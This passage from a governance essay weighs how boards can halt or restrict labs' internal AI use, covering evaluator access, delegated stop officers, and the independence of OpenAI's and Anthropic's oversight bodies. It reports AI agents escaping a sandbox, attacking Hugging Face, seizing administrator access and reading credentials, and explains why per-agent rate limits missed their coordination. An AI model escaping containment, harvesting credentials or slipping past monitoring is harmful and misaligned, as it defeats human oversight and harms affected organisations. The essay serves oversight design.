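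Even with unlimited access, a board would struggle to review the volume of material that agents produce. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A board that sends investigators will have the same difficulty, and may end up relying on models to analyze what other models did.

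### How far Anthropic has got

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access, as the company had pledged. Anthropic's terms are closer to the original idea than OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams have | Agreed models, periods and questions |
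| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | People on OpenAI's approved list; others after involving OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material withheld for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |

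Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report. Including practices is important because it covers whether a company does what its safety policies require, a question OpenAI's pilots leave out. The ban on access to model architecture could limit METR's review. A model's design affects whether anyone can read its reasoning, so METR might have to judge the monitoring without seeing one of the things the monitoring depends on.

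These terms came out of a dispute. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

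METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only the top tier also gets access like an employee's. A company could truthfully say that it hosts many independent evaluators even if most of them are in the lowest tier.

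The arrangement is also only weeks old, and METR has yet to show what it can publish when a finding is embarrassing. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It expects them to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models, which would include decisions like OpenAI's of 27 June.

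UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. A bank inspector who finds a dangerous practice reports to an agency that can order the bank to stop it. METR can publish what it finds, but someone at Anthropic would have to order a halt.

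## What the board can stop, and how fast

A board's power over an internal use of a model depends on who must act to stop it and what happens if the board does nothing.

### From advice to approval that runs out

The powers a company could give its board run from weak to strong:

| Power | Who must act for a use to stop | If the board does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Management, if it agrees | The use goes ahead |
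| Advice that management must answer | Management, which has to explain any refusal | The use goes ahead, and nobody has to explain anything |
| Delay | The board, for a fixed period; after that, management | The use goes ahead on schedule |
| Veto | The board | The use goes ahead |
| Approval right | Nobody, if the use is new; the board, if it has already approved the use | A new use cannot begin, but an approved one continues |
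| Approval that lapses | Nobody | A new use cannot begin, and an approved one ends on its expiry date |

A duty to explain leaves the decision with management but creates a record. An executive can brush off a warning in conversation more easily than they can sign a statement that the schedule mattered more, because directors or a court may read the statement later.

Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. Both requests concerned releases, and OpenAI has not said when or why the committee made them. A board can delay a release that hasn't happened yet, but if staff are already using a model, the board needs the power to suspend that use.

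An approval right is strongest before a use begins. Once the board has approved a use, it must act to stop it, just as a board with a veto must. That is a serious weakness for internal deployment, where a model approved in March may have new tools and new training by June. If approval lapses after a set period, staff who want to continue have to return to the board and show what has changed.

Stix and colleagues list expiring authorisation tokens among the technical controls a company could adopt. A token is a digital pass that a system checks before it grants access. A company could set each token to expire on the day the board's approval ends, so access would end without anyone giving an order.

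The drawback of expiring approvals is the workload. If a company had 40 approved internal uses and each approval lasted 90 days, the board would face about 162 renewals a year, or three a week, and would probably start to approve them with little scrutiny. If approvals lasted 30 days for the four riskiest uses and a year for the other 36, the board would face about 85 renewals a year. The company might suggest that low-risk approvals renew automatically unless the board objects, which would save more time but would turn the board's power over those uses back into a veto.

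### Restricting a use

A halt ends all use of a model, while a restriction lets some use continue. A board might allow fewer users, take away certain tools, bar the model's use in AI research or cut off its internet access.

These restrictions deal with different dangers. Cutting the number of users leaves fewer people who could misuse the model, but it does little about a scheming model, which may need only one careless user. Removing tools limits what the model can do directly, though it might still persuade an engineer to do the rest. A ban on using the model for AI research addresses the loss-of-control scenario best, but it is the hardest to define because almost any software written at a frontier developer helps research somehow. The board would do better to name the forbidden actions, such as starting training runs, editing training code or grading other models.

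Test flights in the United States work in a similar way. Stix and colleagues describe how the Federal Aviation Administration issues a certificate for experimental use that confines a new aircraft to a designated area, away from densely populated places. This gives the agency an option between grounding the aircraft and letting it fly anywhere.

A board that can only halt a model, and not restrict it, may seldom act. Suppose a month's halt would cost the developer 40 million dollars, and the accident the board fears would cost everyone a total of 1 billion dollars. The halt is worth its cost only if the chance of an accident that month is above 4 per cent. Suppose also that cutting off the model's internet access would cost 4 million dollars and prevent four in five such accidents. That is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.5 per cent. If the board puts the chance at 2 per cent and can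 only halt the model, it should not act, even though cutting off internet access would have been worthwhile.

The same invented figures show how the option of a restriction can make a halt less likely. If the board can choose either, it should prefer the restriction to a halt until the chance of an accident reaches 18 per cent, because below that level removing the remaining risk is not worth another 36 million dollars. Executives who want to avoid a halt will therefore usually have a restriction to offer, and they will tend to be optimistic about how many accidents it would prevent.

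The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt such estimates. The agents were already in a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. If a board had ordered "no internet access" that week, the company would have believed it was already complying. When a board is considering a halt because a model escaped a restriction, it should be slow to accept a similar restriction instead.

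### Who decides that a case must come to the board

A board cannot halt or restrict a use that is never brought to it. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new OpenAI models before release. In May 2026, witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI described cases in which this review was skipped or nearly skipped. Their accounts are easy to confuse because they concern more than one model.

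Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports this exchange but does not name the model. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, the general counsel.

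Tasha McCauley, a former director of OpenAI's nonprofit, said Altman had made the false claim about GPT-4 Turbo, before its launch in India, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, which carries a Business Insider report.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also described a deployment in India, but of GPT-4. She said Microsoft released a version of the model there through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. It adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

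These were probably two separate events. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, months after Microsoft built GPT-4 into Bing, so the Indian launch fits Campbell's account better. McCauley, or the report of her testimony, seems to have combined it with the claim about the lawyers.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. This is hard to reconcile with Murati's account, in which she checked whether the exemption was real. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, to assume the claim was true. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no firsthand knowledge of whether a review took place.

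Altman's reported answers were general. When told that several people had accused him of lying to or misleading them, he said he was not aware of the specific accusations and did not agree with them, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. He attributed his 2023 dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reports. He did not address what he told Murati about the lawyers in either answer.

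The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety reviews. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that OpenAI had argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's AI company.

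Despite these doubts, the accounts suggest some rules for a board. If Murati is right, a model would have received an improper exemption if she had not decided to ask a colleague. A company could require the lawyer who grants an exemption to send it to the board in writing, so that nobody has to rely on an executive's summary. If Campbell is right, the rules also have to bind any business partner that holds a copy of the model.

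The board should also report its own decisions. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one of them. A one-line notice from the committee to the directors would have prevented the confusion, whatever its cause.

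All of these cases involved products intended for customers, which makes a missing review relatively easy to notice. For internal use, somebody has to decide whether a new tool or a wider group of users counts as a new case for the board to review. A project team that makes this decision is judging its own work, while executives can use it to keep the board away from the uses they care about most.

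It is safest for the board to decide the limits of its own jurisdiction, as courts usually do. Staff would bring it every case that met any trigger on a written list, and the board could call in any other case it heard about. The company would hold off on a disputed use until the board had ruled. Board members could gradually claim authority over ordinary engineering, so the company's directors might let the board call in cases only on stated safety grounds.

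The access system could then help enforce the board's review. If it denied a model permission to start training runs without a reference number from the board, a team could not skip the review just by deciding that none was needed. An administrator could still override the system, but would have to do so knowingly and would leave a record.

### What happens while the board assembles

During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. If the weekend lasted 72 hours, that is about 240 an hour, and if it lasted 48 hours, about 350. The number of actions that a stop comes too late to prevent depends on how quickly someone can order it:

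| Time from alarm to stop | Actions in the meantime |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 to 6 |
| 1 hour | 240 to 350 |
| 8 hours | 1,900 to 2,800 |
| 24 hours | 5,700 to 8,500 |

Convening a board of outside members within a day on a weekend would be quick, but by then the attacker would have taken thousands of actions, perhaps half of the attack's total.

These are averages, and the agents may have worked in bursts. The actions also differed greatly in importance. Stealing one credential can do more damage than a thousand failed login attempts, and the worst step may come in the first ten minutes. A faster stop reduces the expected harm but may still come too late.

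The times in the table also start from an alarm, and OpenAI had none that weekend. The power to stop within minutes would have been useless without monitoring to alert someone.

The actions averaged about 24 per agent across some 700 agents, or one every two to three hours, so each agent may have looked no busier than usual. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting how often a system may send requests. A per-agent limit would probably have let all of these actions through, and only a limit on the combined activity of agents working on the same target could have caught them. To set such a limit, the company would have had to know that supposedly isolated agents were working together.

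### The delegated stop

The automatic lockouts in Stix and colleagues' plan can take effect in seconds, but they cover only the violations their designers foresaw. The board can deal with unforeseen problems in its daily reviews, but the model may have taken thousands of actions by then. Filling this gap requires a person who can judge an unfamiliar situation and act within minutes.

In a delegated stop, the board gives a named officer standing authority to stop an internal use of a model immediately, and reviews the decision afterwards. The officer doesn't need permission from the chief executive or from the team whose work would be stopped.

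An on-call engineer could act fastest because she is already monitoring the systems, but she may be junior, and the people whose experiment she interrupts may decide her next promotion. A chief information security officer knows the systems and has the rank to give orders, but may have approved the arrangements that are failing. The head of safety is a natural choice at many companies but usually reports to the chief executive. An officer employed by the board would have the fewest conflicts of interest, but would depend on others to explain what was going wrong.

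An officer with delegated authority to order a stop needs instructions from the board on when to use it, as well as rank and technical knowledge. The OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June against stopping the cybersecurity evaluation may have made an honest mistake on the evidence they had. Such an officer might have made the same mistake unless the board had told her in advance to stop first whenever isolated agents appeared to be acting together.

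A company can also name more than one officer and let any of them act alone. Suppose two officers see the same ambiguous warning and each has a 60 per cent chance of ordering a stop. The chance of a stop is 84 per cent if either can order it alone, but 36 per cent if both must agree. These figures assume that the officers judge independently, which colleagues who share a chat channel may not do.

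Letting either of two officers stop a use alone makes a needed stop more likely, but it also leads to more wrong stops. If each officer would wrongly stop 5 per cent of harmless uses that trigger a warning, and their errors are independent, they would stop nearly 10 per cent between them. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to 0.25 per cent. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a wrong stop does.

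A mistaken stop usually has a modest cost, because the board can reverse it. If a model doubles the pace of research, a one-day stop sets the work back by half a day. Suppose the delay and the idle computing power cost 2 million dollars, while a justified stop prevents an accident costing 300 million. The officer's stops then pay for themselves if at least one in 150 is justified, so she should be willing to stop a use that is probably harmless.

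She would soon lose her authority if 149 of every 150 stops were mistaken. Researchers who had lost several days to false alarms would complain to the chief executive, and some would stop reporting oddities that might set off another. The board can make mistaken stops less disruptive by letting her restrict a use before halting it, for instance by freezing only the agents that share a network. It should also make clear that mistaken stops made in good faith are part of the job and won't be punished.

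Stopping a system in the wrong way can be dangerous. If the officer switches off a model that monitors other models, those models keep running without monitoring, so she has to stop them first. An agent interrupted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Shutting down a server can destroy records that investigators need. A stop order should therefore normally be to pause the agents and save their state, and nothing should be deleted until the board or its investigators have agreed.

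The company also has to decide what happens if the board fails to review a stop. If the stop expires after two days, executives who disagree with it can wait it out, especially if a board member is slow to respond. If it lasts until the board rules, a disorganised board could keep a harmless model switched off for weeks. A reasonable compromise is to keep the stop in force but let management demand a meeting within 48 hours. The officer should not be able to lift the stop herself, because executives would then put all their pressure on her.

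### Carrying out the order

Neither the officer nor the board will usually have the passwords to stop anything themselves. Under Stix and colleagues' plan, the board would depend on the company's Internal Deployment Team to do it. If the board ordered an engineer on that team to stop and the chief executive ordered the same engineer to continue, the engineer would have to choose which order to obey.

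The company can issue a standing instruction, signed by the chief executive and the directors, that staff must carry out the oversight board's stop orders before disputing them. Whether executives could withdraw the instruction depends on the legal protection for the board's power. Even if they could, the instruction would help an engineer who receives a stop order on a Saturday night and has to decide whom to obey.

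The officer also needs to know what to switch off. Stix and colleagues want companies and governments to write disaster resilience plans that set out who has which powers and at which "choke points" they can contain an incident. For an internal model, those points would include the computing jobs that run it, the credentials it uses and its network connections. The board could test both proposals by asking the company, before an important use is approved, to stop it once and time how long that takes. If a stop takes six hours, the officer's right to order one within minutes is much less useful than it appears.

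The order may also miss some uses of the model. Staff can shut down the main service while a copy that a team has fine-tuned (trained further) for its own purposes keeps running elsewhere. Agents that started before the order may continue until they finish their tasks. Other software may call the model without the software's owners realising it.

In the summer of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, the agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of the company's stored credentials. Cancelling the agents' original permissions would not have been enough, since they might have used someone else's. The company would have had to shut down the agents' computing jobs and replace every credential they could have seen.

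A board can partly verify that a model has been shut off. It can ask an outside technician to confirm that every known route to the model fails, and it can compare the access logs with records of which chips are running which jobs, because a model cannot run without computing power. Two sets of records from different teams are more reliable than the project manager's assurance alone because they are less likely to contain the same error, but a determined insider, or an agent with administrator access, might be able to alter both.

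These checks can show that the known uses have stopped, but not that no copy of the model is running anywhere. Before accepting that a halt is complete, the board should ask the company how it searched for copies.

Restrictions are often harder to verify than halts. After a halt, any request that reaches the model is a violation. After a ban on using the model for AI research, the logs may contain thousands of permitted requests from the same engineers, and someone has to read the code to tell whether the model was fixing a payroll tool or improving its successor. A ban on starting training runs is easier to check, because each run needs a large block of chips and leaves a record of who requested it.

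## Independence: who appoints, sits on and can remove the board

Executives do not need to defy a stop order if they can replace the people who gave it. Companies call all sorts of bodies "independent", sometimes only because the members are not employees. Six questions make the claim easier to check:

| Part of independence | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the members, and who chose the first ones? |
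| Removal | Who can dismiss a member, for what reasons and by what majority? |
| Pay and equity | Do the members, or the body they serve, lose money when the company slows down? |
| Other business ties | Do members' own firms buy from the company, sell to it or invest in its market? |
| Staff and lawyers | Can members get facts and legal advice from people who do not work for management? |
| Protection from abolition | Who can abolish the board or cut its powers, and how quickly? |

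A board can pass five of these tests and still lack independence because it fails the sixth. For example, a panel of professors with no business ties is not independent if the chief executive alone can dissolve it.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee should often choose the first members, as one did for Meta's Oversight Board. They think a board is more independent if it then fills its own vacancies, because otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction through new appointments. But if the first members are poorly chosen, they may choose poor successors. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, partly because employees petitioned against some of its members.

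Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaching the board's code of conduct, and never for the member's decisions. Executives could still remove a member by waiting for the term to end and not renewing it. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, which gives them a reason to please whoever decides on renewals. A single long term would remove that incentive.

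Pay can be a problem if it is too low or too high. Axon gave its ethics board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which buys little of an expert's time. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums, which they might not want to lose. That board's budget is about $20 million a year. Meta funds the trust behind the board several years in advance, so the company cannot easily cut the budget in response to a ruling it dislikes.

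Too much protection also causes problems. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. A political dispute later led several American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, according to Fortune (2026). Law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that board members could do what they wanted, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". An oversight board could likewise be wrong about a model for years. One compromise is to require two votes, six months apart, to remove a member or abolish the board. Executives could not use that procedure to rescue a particular project, but the company could still remove a board that had persistently failed.

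### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company. According to Not For Private Gain, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board in early September 2026. The exception was Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. A director on both boards could approve a research plan for the company and then review its safety for the Foundation.

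The overlap has some advantages. Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is planning. In both roles, they must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They must also attend annual training on their duties to each board. However, the company's chief compliance officer gives that training with outside lawyers, and OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

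The agreements with the attorneys general required that, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. On 9 September, OpenAI announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report does not mention whether he also sits on the company's board. If he does not, OpenAI has met the requirement.

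If nobody else has joined or left, two of the eleven directors would then serve only the Foundation. The other nine could outvote them on any proposal to narrow the committee's authority. The two would have more influence inside the committee. If it had five members, they would need only one ally to stop a release.

*Not For Private Gain* also says that six of the ten September directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is another large customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Sam Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's suppliers and partners.

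Directors' outside business ties differ in how much they would affect a decision about internal use. A bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff loses little if OpenAI's researchers stop using an unreleased model for a month, and it may want a cautious supplier. An investor in data centres depends more on rapid growth across the industry. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company can claim an independent majority if independence means only not being an employee. Under the agreements, OpenAI's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

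The Foundation has a larger financial interest in the company than most of its directors do. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. If news of a halt cut the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend that year. Even directors who considered only the Foundation's mission could believe that a smaller endowment would harm it.

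The committee also seems to lack staff. The company must provide the Foundation with personnel and resources at no cost, under an agreement that is not public. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Any employees the company lent to the committee would need a guarantee that they could not lose their jobs or promotions over what they told the committee.

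OpenAI may go public in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments of Vélez and Vince with these plans. A listing would not by itself cancel the SSC's rights, because a company's contracts normally continue when its shares change hands. The Foundation also holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create any other stock that votes for directors or to amend its charter in ways that harm the Foundation.

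New investors could not take away the OpenAI Foundation's Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. But nearly all the Foundation directors who would decide also sit on the company's board, where they might want the highest possible share price. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights. *Not For Private Gain* has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that both those rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after a stock market listing.

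### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees have less direct power than the SSC, but they are better insulated from the company's finances. Anthropic says its five trustees are independent and have no financial interest in the company. The trust's Class T stock lets it elect directors but gives it no share of the profits, so the trustees would lose no money through that stock if a halt reduced Anthropic's value by billions.

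Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Executives therefore don't control appointments, although a trustee who annoyed the others could lose the seat within a year. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, the trustees in October 2026 were the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, who had just filled one of two vacancies.

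None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. Christiano, a former trustee, now sits on OpenAI's committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". General judgement may be enough for a trust that chooses directors, but it would not be enough for a board that had to decide whether a particular model was hiding its aims.

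The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and the number was due to rise to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who advised the company. By early October 2026 it could elect four of seven, though one of those seats was vacant. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust will generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. However, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three of the seven directors, while other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders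 are likely to control.

If that account is accurate, the trust can be sure of only three votes in seven. The founders could block a nominee who seemed too willing to halt the company's research, and keep a seventh director whom the trust wanted to remove. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules usually require this committee to be independent, but the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Although the trust is meant to limit executives, this exemption has helped one keep a say over who joins the board.

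A large majority of stockholders may also be able to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers' 2023 account describes this failsafe and says the required majority rises over time. AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company's charter did not contain the failsafe in early October, loops found, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public.

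The listing gives the founders more say in such decisions. Founder LLC, a company they own, will hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven co-founders will direct the company, so four people can decide how it votes. Each continuing founder gets one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If two founders left, three people could direct the share.

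Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees will receive a special class of stock that votes only on limited matters, presumably including this one. They might therefore decide whether the trust kept its powers in a dispute over a halt. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, but many will also own shares that would lose value in a long halt.

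The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but it would also give more voting power to the founders, who include the chief executive and the president. An oversight board needs to be independent of the people who decide on internal use. At Anthropic those people are the founders, and the share does not protect the trust from them.

The trust also acts slowly, because it has to work through the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The board's new safety and risk committee may be able to act faster. The trust elected both of its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, so it is an obvious candidate for the directors' committee that the White House Accord requires. Anthropic could give the committee the power to halt an internal use without changing the trust.

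| Part | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board | The existing trustees |
| Removal | The Foundation's board | The other trustees, at least by not re-electing someone after a year |
| Pay and equity | The Foundation owns a stake worth close to $200 billion | The trust's stock has no economic value |
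| Other business ties | Six of ten Foundation directors in September 2026 | Anthropic describes trustees as financially disinterested |
| Staff and lawyers | No publicly known staff for overseeing the company | Not publicly known |
| Protection from abolition | A contract, Class N stock and agreements with two attorneys general | Class T stock, subject to the stockholders' failsafe |

### Who should sit on the board

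Members of an oversight board for internal deployment need to understand the models, act quickly and be willing to upset the company's leaders, and few people meet all three requirements.

| Members | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | They know the systems and can meet within the hour | Executives control their pay and careers |
| Company directors | They already have legal authority over the company | They meet rarely and may own shares or depend on management for facts |
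| Outside experts | They have technical knowledge and fewer reasons to please executives | They need time to learn what is running, and may have worked for the company or its rivals |
| Government officials | The company cannot dismiss them, and they can handle classified information | They answer to politicians, whose aims may change at an election |
| A mixture | Members can correct one another's blind spots | Each group can block the others or trade favours with them |

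Outside experts are harder to find than the table suggests, because few people understand frontier models well and most of those who do have some connection with a developer. Christiano, for example, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten their creators. When he joined the Foundation's board, he wrote that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near future and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it enough.

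His past work for OpenAI could make him sympathetic to former colleagues, though his public statement suggests he would still be willing to oppose them. A strict ban on former employees would have excluded him and left the committee with less technical knowledge. It might do less harm to require disclosure and a waiting period, and to bar members from taking a job at the company for some years after they leave the board.

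Conflicts of interest also matter more on a small board. Schuett and colleagues found that most ethics boards had between 10 and 20 members, which is too many to convene at short notice. If two members of a five-person board had to recuse themselves, two of the remaining three could approve a dangerous use. The company could appoint alternates in advance so that recusals don't reduce the number of members who must agree.

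Secrecy affects each group differently. Employees already have access to unreleased models but may lose their jobs if they speak publicly. Outside experts are bound by confidentiality agreements, so they could not fully explain a resignation in protest. Officials could classify the subject, and even the company's directors might then not learn why a project had stopped or continued.

Long fixed terms and appointments by more than one branch of government would make officials less dependent on the politicians in office. But a company cannot promise these protections by itself, since they depend on public law.

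A company can give outside experts technical staff, secure access and an officer who can stop a model before the experts meet, but it cannot easily make employees independent of their managers. This favours a board with a majority of outside experts, where employees attend to answer questions but do not vote. At least one company director should probably attend too, so that the company's board hears about a refusal before the chief executive can play it down. Officials could receive the same reports but have no vote, unless a statute gave them a clear role.

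### A mixed committee in fiction

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), includes an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Researchers at OpenBrain, an invented American developer, find worrying but inconclusive evidence that their most capable internal model is misaligned. A Chinese competitor is close behind, and the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model.

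At that point the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on, and the AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control. The same kind of committee makes both choices, so the story contains no prediction about how a mixed board would behave, and fiction couldn't be evidence of that anyway. It can still help readers work out how the committee's rules might affect such a choice.

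Suppose such a committee had five company leaders who all wanted to keep using a model and five officials who all wanted to stop. These numbers are not from the story. If halting use required six votes, it would continue, but if continuing required six votes, it would stop. A company could therefore give government half the seats and still keep control by making continued use the default.

Adding three outside experts would break the deadlock, but both sides would then try to influence them. The company could offer research grants, and the government could offer official posts. The experts would need protection from both, as well as staff who could tell them whether the evidence against the model was sound. Without such staff, they might trust whichever side explained the evidence more confidently.

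If there is a competitor, company leaders would fear losing their lead, and officials might fear a rival country's military power. A committee of ten people with different employers could then look balanced even though all ten had the same reason to oppose a halt. Predicting whether a mixed committee will really disagree requires knowing what each group would lose from a halt.

### What makes a stop binding

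A halt is legally binding if someone can enforce it and the company cannot quickly repeal the board's authority. Companies can protect that authority in several ways:

| Protection | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bylaws, the company's internal rules | Shareholders and, at most companies, the directors | Mainly directors and shareholders |
| Contract | The company and the other party together | The other party, in court |
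| Rights attached to a special class of shares | Usually nobody without the consent of that class | The holder of those shares |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The parties to the agreement | The attorney general, in court |
| Statute | The legislature | Whichever officials the law names |

Bylaws are quick to write and often quick to change. A contract lasts longer because the company cannot amend it alone, but someone has to be willing to enforce it. If OpenAI ignored the SSC, the Foundation would have to enforce its contract with the company, and most of the directors making that decision would also sit on the company's board. The attorney general's agreement is valuable partly because it gives an outsider a reason and a right to intervene.

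The holder of a special share can replace directors who refuse to obey an oversight board, and ordinary investors cannot vote that right away. But replacing directors may take weeks, and the new directors still have to order the company to comply. OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T stock both work in this indirect way. A company could also attach a narrower right to a special share, requiring the holder's consent for specified internal uses to continue.

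A statute could go further by making it illegal to continue a use after the board orders a halt. The existing state laws do this only for a developer whose own framework gives the board that power. A law that required developers to give the board that power would be much harder for executives to escape, but also harder to correct if legislators designed the board badly.

### When leaders would obey

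Even a binding order can fail if a company's leaders lose little by ignoring it. Suppose the leaders care only about minimizing their losses. Let *d* be the loss from the delay, *b* the immediate loss from resignations and bad publicity if they override the board, *p* the chance that a legal protection then takes effect, and *L* the loss if it does. The leaders will comply if the expected loss from an override, *b* + *pL*, is greater than *d*.

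The eight-week halt discussed earlier sets research back by 1.6 weeks with the less useful model and by 6.4 weeks with the more useful one. If each lost week costs $100 million, the delay costs $160 million in the first case and $640 million in the second. Overriding any board is assumed to cost $40 million immediately. All the figures below are invented to compare the protections.

| Protection | Expected cost of overriding | Delay costs $160 million | Delay costs $640 million |
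|---|---|---|---|
| Bylaw that the directors can repeal | $40 million | Override | Override |
| Statute with a certain fine of $1 million | $41 million | Override | Override |
| Contract: 80% chance of a $100 million penalty | $120 million | Override | Override |
| Special shares: 20% chance that new directors dismiss the leaders, who would give up $1 billion to avoid it | $240 million | Comply | Override |
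| Attorney general's agreement: 50% chance of a court order costing $800 million | $440 million | Comply | Override |
| Contract, special shares and agreement together | $720 million | Comply | Comply |
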